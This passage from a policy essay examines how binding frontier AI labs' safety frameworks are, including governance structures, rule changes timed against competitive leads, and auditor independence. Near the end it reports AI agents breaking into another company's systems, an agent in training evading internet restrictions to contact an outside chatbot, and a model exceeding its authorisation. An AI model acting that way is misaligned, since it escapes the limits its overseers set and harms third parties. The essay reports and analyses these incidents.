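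Because the clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, a developer that is far ahead could make the same promise and never have to do anything. The promise could also make another company's lead more destabilizing, because OpenAI's researchers and computers would be working for the company already in front. The 2018 Charter warned of a race that left no time for safety precautions. Joining forces with the leader would help with that danger, but not with the danger that one company becomes too powerful for anyone to check.

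### What remains of OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above an investor's cap would go to the nonprofit. The caps made a very large lead less valuable to investors, which should have made the lead easier to give up.

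A cap on investors' returns can greatly reduce their incentive to break a promise to pause, but it may not remove it. In the example above, suppose a cap took nine-tenths of the lead's value above $20 billion. A $200 billion lead would then be worth $38 billion to investors, and a pause would cost them $11.4 billion instead of $60 billion. If breaking the promise cost them only $10 billion, they would still come out $1.4 billion ahead.

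The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was tested hardest in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A board that could point to a clear breach of a safety threshold might do better, since this one was not enforcing a threshold and explained its decision badly. But the episode suggests that a board with all the legal power it needs can still be unable to use it if the staff and investors can rebuild the company elsewhere.

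In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had negotiated conditions for the change. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt the release of a model, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

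On the fourth test, this is better than anything Anthropic has, because two public officials can take OpenAI to court. It does less well on the other tests. No measurable event obliges the committee to act. Most members of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so they would often be checking their own decisions. The Foundation also has money at stake. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% share would be worth $325 billion, though later funding rounds have probably reduced the percentage. The Foundation would spend this money on charity, but its board would still have a reason to avoid reducing the company's value.

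The power to halt a release also does little about a destabilizing lead, since the company could go on using the model itself.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles Spinoza's judges more closely. Its trustees have no equity and choose their own successors, and Anthropic designed the Trust to eventually elect a majority of the directors. The trustees gained their powers over outside reviews only with version 3.2 of the safety framework, which took effect on 29 April 2026. That version also requires Anthropic to brief them regularly. Without these briefings, they wouldn't know when to ask for a review.

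Anthropic gave the trustees these newer powers in one version of its safety framework and could withdraw them in another, because amendments require the board's approval but not the trustees'. Their right to elect directors is more secure because it is attached to a special class of shares. But Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

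If that rule survived the listing, its effect now depends largely on the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. If their votes count the same way under the rule, outside investors could not weaken the Trust against the founders' wishes. The Trust has less protection from the founders themselves, who would need the support of only some of the other shareholders to weaken it, even though it is supposed to check their judgement as executives.

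The listing also gave more people the right to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can sue over a failure to balance profit against its public purpose. That threshold is low for a company worth more than $1 trillion. But most people who own $2 million of Anthropic's shares are more likely to complain about a delay than about Anthropic failing to delay.

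The trustees cannot stop a training run directly. They would have to elect new directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive. In the meantime, a developer improving at double speed could pull much further ahead. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the Trust an important missed opportunity. He would rather have it than not, but sees little reason to rely on it, given who the trustees are and how Anthropic has behaved. The trustees' new powers, which came into force four weeks after he wrote this, answer part of his complaint but don't give the trustees a way to stop anything.

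The other developers have bound themselves less. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could reverse any promise he made on the company's behalf. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024.

### A promise to share the winnings

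In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a contract in which an AI developer promises to give away a large share of its profits if they exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. The developer signs while such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs it little at the time.

A windfall clause could do well on all five tests. Audited accounts would show when the promise applied, the developer could not change the contract on its own, and the recipients could sue for the money. The payment would grow with the company's profits, whatever its rivals did. No frontier developer is known to have signed one, and OpenAI's profit caps were the closest equivalent.

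But it is a promise to share money, which a developer could keep without ever slowing down. It would also take effect very late, because one per cent of world output is about $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion before any costs, and the company declared its acceleration threshold met soon afterwards. A developer could have a dangerous lead for years before it owed anything. A clause with a much lower starting point would reduce the temptation to race, as the profit caps did, but investors would be less likely to accept it.

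### Promises that depend on rivals' promises

A developer can make its promise to hold back conditional on its rivals doing the same. In the example, pausing alone would cost $12 billion and pausing together would cost $6 billion. A promise that takes effect only when every rival has signed never exposes the developer to the higher cost. Many treaties similarly come into force only once a set number of countries have ratified them.

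The drawback of a pledge that binds only if every developer signs is that the most reluctant one decides for everyone. If four companies sign and a fifth refuses, all five can carry on. Each signatory can also blame the fifth, even if it privately hoped someone would refuse.

After the agreement takes effect, each company still gains by cheating in secret. Schelling illustrates a partial solution with two people who would each like to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but don't trust each other enough to go first. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. Similarly, developers could pause for two weeks at a time and extend the pause only after inspectors confirmed that the others had stopped too. This works best when there are few companies and cheating is easy to detect. Chip use is easier to inspect than research ideas, so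 companies might stop large training runs but keep improving their methods.

Splitting a promise into steps would not help much if a developer made the promise alone. Suppose a pause would cost the developer $60 billion, and it divided the pause into ten steps of $6 billion each. It could break the promise at the first step, lose its reputation, worth $10 billion, once, and then ignore the other nine steps. If rivals had joined the promise, a breach would also lead them to stop holding back, and the developer would have to race again.

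Anthropic's promise to match the precautions of careful competitors and OpenAI's November call for a shared limit on capability are both of this kind. Neither is an agreement that other companies have signed.

### Staff who can report or resign

Employees can see things that outsiders can't, such as an unreleased model or a training run that started early. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on how staff can report breaches of its safety framework. The new version adds ways to report, protects those who use them from retaliation, and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. California's SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

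Reporting makes a breach more likely to be discovered, which strengthens a clear promise but does little for a vague one. An employee who thinks a three-month lead is "significant" can't easily accuse executives of breaking the promise when they read the word differently. If the company amends the promise before acting against it, employees have no breach to report.

Employees can also threaten to resign. One researcher who leaves may have little effect, but a developer can't easily replace a whole team. Leaving used to be especially costly at OpenAI, which asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and could cancel their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists reported it. OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat of mass resignation can be in November 2023, but they used it to bring back the chief executive. Most employees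 of a leading developer own shares in it and believe in its mission, so they are at least as likely to resist a pause as to demand one.

### The case against binding

A binding promise can lock in a mistake. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, thinks that he and others underestimated how hard it is to choose the right rule in advance. For example, to meet the old framework's goal of protecting models from theft, Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it safer in general. He adds that when a rule seems unreasonable to staff, they tend to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

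He also thinks that promises can work without being binding. In his view, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain kinds of misuse without its public goal, and the prospect of embarrassment was enough to get many teams to cooperate. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) makes a similar point from outside the company. Painter, METR's policy director, found that written thresholds led developers to hire more people for security and safety, because executives realised that this work might one day delay their next model. Both observations fit the numbers above, since embarrassment can be enough to make a developer keep a promise that costs little, but is unlikely to make it accept a pause that costs $60 billion.

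The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a deeper objection to the comparison with Ulysses. He argued that citizens who want to change their constitution are often still rational and may simply disagree with the people who wrote it. Executives may likewise have good grounds for changing a promise. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic whom Zvi quotes, accepts this. He thinks the company's old framework was unworkable and that it was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be penalized. His position makes sense if the penalty is meant to discourage companies from making promises they can't keep, though it means a company might sometimes be penalized for doing the right thing.

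Developers have usually dealt with the risk of a bad rule by adding an escape clause, like the one in the original proposal by Karnofsky and METR. A developer that used that clause would have to call for the state to intervene, but Painter said in 2025 that nobody had settled what would count as such a call, or how the company should keep the public informed. Anthropic's previous framework had a similar clause, which required the company to "invest significantly" in making a case for regulation to the US government. A company that already employs lobbyists could claim to meet this requirement without changing anything.

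Schelling warned that a visible loophole weakens a commitment before anyone uses it, because everyone expects the other side to argue its way out. Escape clauses like these also let a developer continue if it concludes that its rivals are reckless and that its own contribution to the danger is small, which gives its executives a reason to believe both. But removing the clause could be worse if a careful developer then had to stop while a careless one took the lead.

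The best reply is for a developer to commit in advance to a procedure and a judge, and to leave the outcome open. It could promise that an outside assessor will measure its acceleration and its lead every quarter, with enough access to do so properly, and publish a verdict the company cannot veto. The developer would not start a larger training run until the verdict was out. It could apply for an exception, but the assessor would decide whether its argument about rivals was good enough. Loosening the arrangement would require the assessor's consent or a year's notice. None of this requires anyone to know in advance how long a pause should be. Many governments handle inflation in a similar way, leaving interest rates to a central bank whose officials don't have to win elections instead of writing a rate into law.

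A promise about procedure also costs less to keep. Suppose each review costs the developer $1 billion in staff time and delay, and refusing one would lose it $10 billion. That loss is enough to make the developer cooperate, even when its lead is worth $200 billion. The developer also has to decide whether to cooperate before it knows the verdict.

Karnofsky is wary of giving outsiders this much influence. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and a company could hardly defend itself in public against an unreasonable verdict without revealing some of it. Letting the company appeal to a second assessor who has seen the same evidence would reduce that risk. The reviewer could also correct a mistake at the next quarterly review, much sooner than a company could get out of a bad fixed rule.

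But if the assessor decides that the developer must pause, obeying again costs $60 billion. The developer would find it harder to defy an assessor it appointed than to reinterpret its own policy, so defiance would probably cost more than $10 billion. Whether it would cost more than $60 billion depends on whether the assessor can impose a penalty that grows with the lead, such as the loss of a large deposit, or can call on a court or regulator to stop the training run.

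## Whether developers relaxed their limits after taking the lead

If developers keep promises only while breaking them would hurt them more than keeping them, we would expect them to loosen their safety frameworks after taking the lead, when they would lose the most by pausing. Many critics believe this has happened. We can roughly test this by comparing the dates when developers changed their rules with Epoch AI's index, which shows who had the strongest public model at the time.

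### Relaxing a limit or clarifying it

Anthropic has put nine versions of its framework into effect since 2023, and many of the edits are trivial. A developer relaxes a limit when it weakens what it must do after a model crosses a threshold, moves a threshold so that models cross it later, or fails to do something it promised. An edit is just a clarification if the old and new wording would lead to the same action in every realistic case.

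Anthropic reviewed its first year under the framework in October 2024 and admitted several small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. The missed deadline and the longer interval both count as relaxing a limit. The term does not imply that the developer was wrong, because relaxing a rule can improve it.

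The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework also widened the exception that let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The new version allowed it if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk. Anthropic did not include this change in its list of the most notable ones.

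The table shows the main changes up to February 2026. "Probably" marks a leader inferred from the release dates of the strongest models.

| Date | Change | First on Epoch's index | Developer's reason | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus, despite reported assurances that it would not push the frontier | Anthropic, with this model | It had made no such promise | It let people believe that it had |
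| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic tests less often and widens its exception for careless rivals | Probably OpenAI | Rushed tests are worse tests | It changed requirements when they became inconvenient |
| 4 February 2025 | Google makes some precautions depend on what rivals do | OpenAI | They achieve little if only one developer adopts them | One careless company can excuse the rest |
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its safety documentation | Probably Google, with this model | The release was experimental | It broke a public commitment |
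| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Probably Google | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels | It dropped a promise that was about to fall due |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Probably Google | The risk would already exist | It invites a race to the bottom |
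| 10 May 2025 | xAI misses its own deadline for a finished framework | OpenAI | None at the time | It did not take the promise seriously |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | OpenAI | The excluded insiders add little risk | It lowered the bar just before it had to clear it |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Disputed | Stopping alone could make the world less safe | It broke its central promise |

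People dispute what Anthropic promised before Claude 3 Opus and who was ahead in February 2026. Of the other seven changes, only one, Google's late documentation, was made by the company in the lead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made six of those seven. If each had led for a third of the time and changed its rules at random, we would expect the leader to have made about two of the six.

However, the index covers only released models. OpenAI published its new framework the day before it released o3, a model it had first shown in December 2024, so it may already have been ahead internally. Counting that change would bring the total to two out of seven. Seven changes are too few to show that leaders relax their limits less often than others, but there is no sign here that they do so more often.

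### Claude 3 Opus and the frontier

Anthropic has faced this accusation the longest. Ruben Bloom, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". Zvi, who reprints this account, had the same impression and says that people made career decisions because of it. The philosopher Robert Long thinks that Anthropic's official position did not strictly imply such a promise, but that the company gave a strong impression of one and benefited from it.

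In March 2023, Anthropic wrote publicly that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. It had since begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Readers could easily have taken this as a policy of staying slightly behind, but Anthropic did not promise to do so. Much of the evidence for a firmer promise comes from private conversations that people recalled years later.

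Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch's index dates to February 2024, then took first place on the index after OpenAI had led for almost a year. But Anthropic had wanted to lead before then. In an investor presentation that leaked in 2023, it proposed a model ten times as capable as the best of the day and argued that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be impossible to catch. If Anthropic was also telling people that it would not push the frontier, it was giving different audiences different accounts of its plans a year before it had a lead to protect.

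The order of events also does not fit the hypothesis. Anthropic took the lead with the same release that broke the supposed assurance, so being ahead could not have been its reason for breaking it. Similarly, Google probably took the lead by releasing a model before publishing its safety report. Both companies may have relaxed a limit to get ahead. Once Anthropic was ahead, it did not change its safety framework for about seven months.

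### A hundred days in 2025

Four companies made six of the changes in the table between 4 February and 14 May 2025. They were not all ahead at once, so they probably had reasons other than being in the lead. In January, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which showed that a cheaper rival could come close to the best American models. In the same month, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, which made strict federal rules less likely. Companies that had hoped their voluntary limits would soon become law for everyone now had less reason to expect this.

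Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The February 2025 version added the condition about rivals while OpenAI was ahead. By September 2025 Google had strong models, but that month's version was stricter in some respects. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended some safety reviews to large deployments inside the company.

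Google's delay in publishing safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro deprived outsiders of information but did not change what its framework required it to do about a dangerous model. Google and other developers had promised to publish safety reports for significant new models. Google released the model on 25 March, a short report on 16 April, and a fuller one later that month. It explained that the first release was an experiment, but anybody could use the model, and the risks of public use are the same whatever the company calls the release. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its commitment.

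OpenAI attached conditions to its April clause. Before adjusting its safeguards, it would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is still a relaxation, because the first version of the framework, from December 2023, did not give OpenAI this option. The new version also removed persuasion from OpenAI's list of tracked dangerous capabilities and left it to the company's product usage rules.

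Anthropic's change in May took effect eight days before the company activated a stronger set of protections called ASL-3. These include measures to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Previously, the only insiders these measures did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. The standard still covered staff without such access.

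Anthropic argued that a biological attack would become much more likely if many people had access to an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees add little to that risk. In automated research, it was mainly worried that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which a model can do without anyone stealing it. Both arguments are serious, but they don't address the risk that one employee steals the weights and publishes them. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", but it is a relaxation by the definition above. OpenAI led Epoch's index at the time.

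Meta and xAI had weaker frameworks from the start. The thresholds in Meta's first framework, from February 2025, depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A model would not meet that test if a rival already sold an equally dangerous one, so Meta did not need to add a comparison with rivals later.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but took six. In July it released Grok 4, which it presented as the best model in the world, and it published a safety report only in August. Its record resembles Google's in March, with less documentation and longer delays. As xAI had missed its own deadline before it could claim to be in front, a lead is a poor explanation for the habit.

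### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made by far the largest change, on 24 February 2026. Until then, it had described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Under the previous version, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide this or an adequate substitute, it would delete the weights and stop training any model of similar or greater ability until the security was ready. Anthropic expected to need these measures rarely.

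| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause until they are ready | No general promise to pause |
| Lower threshold for automated research | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Removed |
| Upper threshold for automated research | A year of AI progress at double the 2018–2024 rate | Kept as the only threshold |
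| Argument that misalignment risks are acceptable | Required at the lower threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Security against state hackers | Required at the upper threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |

In the required argument, which Anthropic called an "affirmative case", the company had to identify the most immediate dangers from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced those dangers to acceptable levels. The rewrite relaxed Anthropic's limits by removing the lower threshold, which moved the trigger later, and by making the affirmative case a recommendation instead of a requirement.

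Williams and Freund write that the default also changed. Under the old framework, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. On paper, then, Anthropic is held to more when it is ahead, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers relaxed their limits after taking the lead.

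Anthropic kept its existing protections and added some duties. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, which cover certain unreleased models, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. By 2 April, it had met two of these goals, including launching ambitious security research projects. Anthropic met these goals quickly, but launching a project is much easier than making a model safe from state hackers.

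The timing of the rewrite looks suspicious. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the lower research threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". Under the old framework, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so it would probably have had to write an affirmative case before long.

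But nobody could have written such a comprehensive policy in two weeks. Anthropic had already reported the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and the framework had been Holden Karnofsky's main work at the company since January 2025. Anthropic also continued to address the subject of the affirmative case. On 10 February it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and it had promised similar reports for later models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Avoiding one more document therefore seems a weak motive for the rewrite.

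The upper thresholds are a stronger example, since the lack of protection against state hackers could have forced a long pause. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching capabilities at that level within two years. He considered the change urgent and wished it had come much sooner. On his account, Anthropic changed its rules because it was approaching a limit that would have been too damaging to obey. He does not mention a lead as a reason, and Jared Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" suggests that at least one of Anthropic's leaders did not think the company had a comfortable lead.

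### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to cause a substantial voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safety, give regulators tested practices to copy and build agreement about the risks. He also expected a completely new kind of policy to change a great deal. But he concedes that the original framework gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and wishes it hadn't.

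Employees had helped create that impression. Zvi reprints an exchange in which somebody complained that the framework did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the framework. He also pointed to Anthropic's promise that, by the time it reached ASL-3, it would develop the conditions for halting at the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3.

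Oliver Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the framework committed the company in advance to keeping its limits. Hubinger has since answered that he was describing where the limits were at the time, not promising that they would never move. This is a fair point about his exact words but a weaker answer to the general complaint, because a limit that the company could move whenever it became inconvenient would not have reassured his critics.

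Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, offers a better defence. He says the company misjudged how favourable politics would be to regulation and cooperation, and is now trying to work out which commitments are most useful. The researcher known as davidad, who does not speak for Anthropic, agrees that voluntary slowdowns made sense when they might have led to an international agreement, but thinks they no longer do. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples of people who made important plans because of the pause commitment, though he supposes there are some.

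Anthropic broke no formal rule, since it had always reserved the right to amend the framework. But it had publicly described the framework as a commitment and let people rely on it, so "broken promise" is a reasonable description in ordinary language. Zvi credits the company with announcing the change before it needed to act on it. He also said he would publicly admit his mistake if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost. The six-week delay in November was a pause, but not a long one.

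Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had and reach a mixed verdict. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its exception for careless rivals, but this would have encouraged it to argue that it was adding little risk even if that was untrue. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which is the option they prefer. They think Anthropic could have promised more, though, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it released very capable models. They also fear that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports.

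### The rewordings after February

Anthropic changed its research threshold twice more, in April and July 2026. On its website it called the April change a clarification, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes," which it said were made to match what it had meant all along.

The baseline was part of the difficulty. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic estimated that AI training had improved about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, multiplying a 4.2-fold annual increase in computing power by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements after training. The threshold was a doubling of this rate, which meant fitting two years of progress into one, a gain of roughly a thousandfold. The threefold figure was an informal estimate. If the true figure was two, the baseline would fall to about 24-fold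 and the threshold to about 550-fold. A developer could nearly halve or nearly double the threshold by changing an assumption that few outsiders could check.

The July version deals with a different problem, in which AI only offsets a slowdown in a developer's progress. Suppose a developer used to gain 10 points a year on some scale of capability. Without AI, it would now gain only 4 because computing power has become scarce, but AI research tools bring it back up to 10. Its progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the developer would have little reason to expect progress to accelerate further.

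This is reasonable if the threshold exists to detect runaway self-improvement. But anyone who compared progress only with what would have happened without AI would have counted the threshold as met, so on that reading the July wording moves the trigger later. A developer that depended on AI for most of its progress could also be dangerous for other reasons. For example, its own researchers might no longer understand how its models were built. The July wording still applied when Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so if Anthropic had changed the wording to avoid a declaration, the change did not work.

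Other changes in 2026 affected who could check the company. In April, Anthropic gave the trustees more power over outside reviews. In July, it stopped guaranteeing that all staff with ordinary clearance would see the complete Risk Report. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees, fewer than 4% of its workforce of about 5,300, and a lightly edited version to the rest. Anthropic said some details had become too sensitive to share widely as the company grew. The July policy also requires it to disclose in general terms when it removes material from the public report.

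In May, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by giving significant help to a capable team whose weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be able to do damage comparable to COVID-19. The new threshold therefore covers less destructive weapons but lets a model give more help before crossing it. Anthropic said the new wording better reflected the danger that worried it. Because it put its Mythos-class models on general release a few weeks later, an outsider would want to know whether those models would have crossed the old threshold.

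### Leaders that held back

Leaders have also held back more than their rules required. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. When Anthropic rewrote its framework six weeks earlier, it removed cyber operations, which it had listed as a capability to watch. No threshold in the framework therefore required the company to hold the model back for this reason. If Amodei is right, Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months by keeping to a limit it had not written down.

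OpenAI had more pressing reasons to hold back. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most training and tool use of its most capable models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do.

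OpenAI led Epoch's index in September with GPT-6 Astra, so these decisions count against the idea that leaders abandon restraint. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because journalists, politicians and regulators were watching OpenAI closely after the break-in, and few customers would want an agent that ignores its instructions. OpenAI could also keep selling the previous Astra while it worked on the next one.

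The previous Astra was a hard test of OpenAI's pledge to pause at the "Critical" level until it had adequate controls. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It formally classified Astra as "Critical" on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with the most dangerous cyber functions restricted.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI kept its pledge, because OpenAI both wrote the pledge and judged whether it had kept it. The company may have worked out adequate controls in under four weeks, or it may have relaxed its most important limit without them, just as the limit began to apply.

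### The lead or the threshold

The timing of the rule changes fits nearness to a threshold better than it fits holding the lead. Anthropic changed its rules seven weeks before it activated ASL-3 and again eight days before. It rewrote them when it expected to need protection from state hackers within two years, and it moved its acceleration threshold four months before declaring that threshold met. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it loosened its framework in April. In August 2026, days after admitting that a model might be at the Critical level, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework.

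Two cases help to separate the effect of leading from the effect of nearing a threshold. When Anthropic took the lead in 2024, its models were well below the thresholds that would have triggered expensive requirements, and it did not change its framework for months. In May 2025 it was behind OpenAI but close to a threshold, and it narrowed its security standard. If the lead had been the main cause, we would expect Anthropic to have relaxed its limits in 2024 and kept them in 2025.

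Developers did not relax every limit they came close to. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, except for the part it had narrowed. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk for biology in July 2025 and added safeguards, and it took a similar precaution over cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. These developers mostly kept their promises when the safeguards were manageable. The promises they dropped or rewrote tended to be ones that could have stopped them from training models or that required security they could not yet provide.

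Developers also have an innocent reason to change a rule shortly before it applies, because people notice a rule's faults when they first have to use it. Anthropic, for example, found that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models improved so quickly after 2024 that a developer was nearly always close to some threshold, so almost any change would look conveniently timed. There are too few cases to separate these explanations from self-interest, or from the effects of competition and politics, which changed at the same time.

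A lead may still matter indirectly, because the company with the strongest model usually reaches each threshold first. It then has to pay for safeguards that its rivals do not yet need, which makes any exception based on what rivals are doing more attractive. Most leads have lasted only weeks, so developers have rarely faced this pressure for long, but a developer with a lead of a year or more would.

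A developer could make the innocent explanation easier to believe by publishing how its current models score under both the old and the new wording whenever it changes a threshold. Outsiders could accept the change as a clarification if the results were the same. If only the old wording would have required action, they would know that the developer had relaxed a limit that was about to apply to it.

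## What makes an outside judge independent

An outside judge is a person or body other than the developer that decides, or publicly assesses, whether the developer has met a threshold. A judge can depend on the developer in several ways at once, though people who call a judge "independent" are often thinking only of money. A nonprofit that takes no fee may still see only the documents the developer selects, and an accountant who sees everything may not be free to publish any of it.

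### Six parts of independence

A fully independent judge would meet six conditions, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. Somebody other than the developer appoints the judge.
2. Somebody other than the developer pays.
3. The judge can see the evidence it needs.
4. It can publish what it finds.
5. Its finding binds the developer.
6. It can come back without an invitation.

The sixth is easy to overlook because it concerns a future assessment. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If an unwelcome finding would halve the auditor's chance of keeping the work, reporting it costs $2.5 million on average. Now suppose a second team rechecks one finding in five, and an auditor caught lying loses $10 million. A false finding then costs $2 million on average, so lying is still cheaper. Honesty becomes cheaper only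 if the second team rechecks more than one finding in four. But if a lottery decides who does the next audit, honesty costs the auditor nothing, and even occasional checks are enough to make lying more expensive.

### When a lottery chooses the auditor

Economists tested something close to this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 factories. The economists left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the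 second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. Their honesty seems to have depended more on who chose, paid and checked them than on their character.

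The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each one mattered. An AI developer that copies only one of these changes, such as using evaluators who take no fee, may get only part of the benefit.

Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to hold a lottery, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer. An engineer there could return to the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI has no equivalent check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI developers is premature, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could find true or false.

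Acceleration is easier to measure than that, since it starts from test scores and dates. Even so, NDTV reported that METR's own staff disagreed somewhat about how much Anthropic had sped up. Two honest teams could reach different figures, so a different result from a second team would not prove that the first had lied. Giving a second team the same data would still be useful, because it could show how much the answer depends on choices such as the baseline.

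### Who pays for a bond rating

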